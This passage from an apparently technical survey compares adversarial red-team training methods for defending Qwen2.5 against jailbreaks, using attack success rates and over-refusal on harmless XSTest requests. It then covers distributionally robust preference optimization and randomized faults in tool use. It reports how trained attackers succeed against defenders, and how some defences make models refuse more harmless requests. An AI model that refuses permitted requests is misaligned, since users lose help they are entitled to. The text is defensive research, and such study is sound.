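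The next table compares defenders built on the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5. AdvGame is a 2025 method by Paulus and coauthors that also uses two models.

| Results from | Defender | Attack success, WildJailbreak | Harmless requests answered, XSTest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | Original model | 86.4% | 94.8% |
| | Self-RedTeam | 48.9% | 96.0% |
| Bullwinkel and colleagues | Original model | 85.9% | 95.6% |
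| | Self-RedTeam | 41.1% | 82.8% |
| | AdvGame | 8.5% | 81.2% |
| | AdvGRPO, larger attacker | 21.2% | 93.6% |
| Yu and colleagues | Original model | 70.1% | 94.0% |
| | Self-RedTeam | 44.2% | 90.4% |
| | MAGIC | 19.8% | 94.5% |
| | DACE | 6.8% | 94.0% |

Each newer method stopped more attacks than Self-RedTeam in the same comparison. The effect on refusals is less clear. Liu and colleagues report that Self-RedTeam slightly increased the share of XSTest requests answered, while the other comparisons show decreases of 12.8 and 3.6 points. Bullwinkel and colleagues took their Self-RedTeam figures from the AdvGame paper, and Yu and colleagues took theirs from *MAGIC*. The success rate of attacks on the original model also differs by 16 points between comparisons, so judges and test settings matter, and figures from different studies are not directly comparable. The choice of harmless requests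 matters too. AdvGRPO with the larger attacker did well on XSTest but answered only 88.8 percent of WildJailbreak's harmless requests, compared with 99.2 percent for the original model.

All these attack rates come from fixed collections of prompts. Yu and colleagues also tested defenders against attackers from other training runs. MAGIC's final attacker succeeded against its own defender 3.8 percent of the time, compared with 16.3 percent for DACE's attacker against the same defender. MAGIC's attacker had become weak, succeeding against four unfamiliar models 14.3 percent of the time, while an untrained attacker succeeded 33.5 percent of the time.

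DACE tries to prevent this decline by rewarding variety and by replaying earlier successful attacks to the defender. Its final attacker succeeded 67.7 percent of the time against the four unfamiliar models, but only 5.3 percent of the time against its own defender. The untrained attacker succeeded 10.3 percent of the time against that defender. Yu and colleagues take the low rates as evidence of a strong defence. They may be right, but the trained attacker did not find the worst case, since the untrained one succeeded more often.

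DACE's defender was much more vulnerable in conversations with several messages. When an existing attack method made ten attempts at each harmful request, it succeeded at least once for 79.1 percent of requests, down from 94.9 percent for the original model. DACE's training used only single messages, so its uncertainty set did not include these conversations.

### Robust training on preferences

The adversary can also act on the training data. Developers often train a model on comparisons, each with a prompt $s$, a preferred response $a^+$ and a rejected response $a^-$. Direct preference optimization (DPO) learns from them without a separate reward model, by minimizing the average of

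$$\ell=-\ln\sigma\Big(\beta\ln\frac{\pi(a^+|s)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a^+|s)}-\beta\ln\frac{\pi(a^-|s)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a^-|s)}\Big).$$

Here $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the model before this training, $\beta$ sets how closely the new model stays to it, and $\sigma$ turns the difference into a probability. The loss is low when training has raised the preferred response's probability more than the rejected one's.

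The people who use the model may have different preferences from those who supplied the comparisons. Xu, Vemuri and colleagues (2025), in *Robust LLM Alignment via Distributionally Robust Direct Preference Optimization*, therefore replace the average over the dataset's distribution $\hat P$ with the worst average over nearby distributions:

$$\min_\pi\ \max_{P:\ D(P,\hat P)\le\rho}\ \mathbb{E}_P[\ell].$$

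The uncertainty set contains distributions of comparisons, and $\rho$ limits their distance from the data. When $D$ is the KL divergence, the adversary gives comparison $i$ a weight proportional to $e^{\ell_i/\tau}$, much as the adversary in RAPO reweights simulators. With $\tau=0.5$, a comparison with a loss of 1.3 gets about five times the weight of one with a loss of 0.5. A loss of 1.3 means the model gives the recorded preference a probability of 27 percent.

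The comparison with the higher loss might represent an underserved group of users or might be mislabeled. Reweighting does not distinguish between these cases, and it cannot add a preference that nobody in the dataset expressed. The KLDPO algorithm also fixes $\tau$ instead of $\rho$, so the designer does not directly choose the size of the uncertainty set.

A second version, WDPO, measures the distance between two distributions by how far data points must move to turn one into the other. It approximates the worst case with a penalty on how sharply the loss changes when a data point changes slightly. The result that justifies this approximation holds when $\rho$ shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt n$ as the number of comparisons $n$ grows, so it does not cover a large change in preferences.

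Other papers place the uncertainty elsewhere. *Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (2025) lets the prompt distribution vary within a total variation ball. *Lightweight Robust Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) treats only the preference labels as uncertain, on the grounds that developers control the prompts and responses but more data may not settle what people prefer. *TPO* (2026) lets the proportions of user groups vary, as well as the prompts and preferences within each group. Its uncertainty set is rectangular within a group, so the adversary can choose the worst preferences for each prompt and then the worst mix of prompts.

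Xu and colleagues tested preference shift by training GPT-2, a small, older language model, on preferences that mostly favoured text expressing fear. As the test preferences shifted toward anger, DPO's performance fell sharply, while both robust versions remained stable. Xu and colleagues also trained a 1-billion-parameter Llama on three pairs of objectives, such as truthfulness and complexity. The robust versions beat DPO on all five test objectives, three of which were not used in training.

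On general benchmarks, KLDPO raised the 8-billion-parameter Llama's instruction-following score from 0.62 to as much as 0.75, but lowered its multistep reasoning score from 0.44 to 0.36 or less. Its mathematics score rose from 0.03 to above 0.20. Even the 1-billion-parameter model scored higher than 0.03 after DPO, at about 0.08, so ordinary DPO probably damaged the larger model, and part of the gain came from avoiding that damage. The experiments support using these methods when preferences are likely to shift, but nobody searched for the worst distribution in the set. The theory covers only simplified policies, and it bounds how far the learned parameters are from the robust optimum but doesn't bound how badly a deployed model can behave.

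### Randomized faults in tool use

In *AgentRobustBench*, Zhou, Yuan and colleagues (2026) applied domain randomization to models that call software tools. They perturbed 199 tasks in 22 ways, which fall into four groups: noisy text, such as typing errors; confusing extra tools; misleading names or descriptions; and runtime errors, such as a tool that times out. They call the misleading names and descriptions "reward" perturbations because these affect information about a tool's cost or speed.

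They then trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model with fixed rules that reward the correct tool name and arguments. The baseline model had learned from 4,000 clean examples. The new model instead learned from 3,984 disturbed examples, which were drawn evenly from all the types of disturbance except runtime errors, not chosen by an adversary. The table shows each model's accuracy on clean tasks and how many percentage points it lost under the disturbances.

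| Model | Clean accuracy | Loss, extra tools | Loss, misleading descriptions | Loss, runtime errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before tool training | 60.8% | 19.5 | 44.6 | 23.7 |
| Clean training | 63.8% | 14.3 | 45.0 | 31.5 |
| Randomized training | 64.3% | 14.7 | 33.1 | 23.1 |

Compared with clean training, randomization narrowed the reward gap by 11.9 points and the gap for runtime errors by 8.4, without reducing clean accuracy. Zhou and colleagues attribute the improvement on runtime errors to persistence. The model trained with randomization gave up less often after its first tool call, although it made slightly more wrong calls.

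The gain on runtime errors is striking because training had included none, but roughly half of the improvement over clean training made up for an earlier loss. Accuracy under runtime errors was 37.1 percent in the original model, before any tool training, 32.3 percent after clean training and 41.2 percent after randomized training. These errors lowered the original model's accuracy by 23.7 points. Clean training widened that gap, and randomized training brought it back to about where it started.

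Training had included misleading descriptions, so the 11.9-point gain was mostly measured under conditions the model had trained on. When Zhou and colleagues trained only on noisy text and extra tools, accuracy with misleading descriptions rose from 18.8 to 23.0 percent. It reached 30.3 percent when training also included misleading descriptions.

These averages are weak evidence of worst-case accuracy. Even after randomized training, runtime errors lowered the model's score by 23 points, and each test contained only one error, always at the first tool call. An adversary could choose the most damaging disturbance for each task or combine several. A stricter score from the same data would count a task as solved only if the model succeeded under every tested disturbance, but this would still be only an upper bound on worst-case accuracy.
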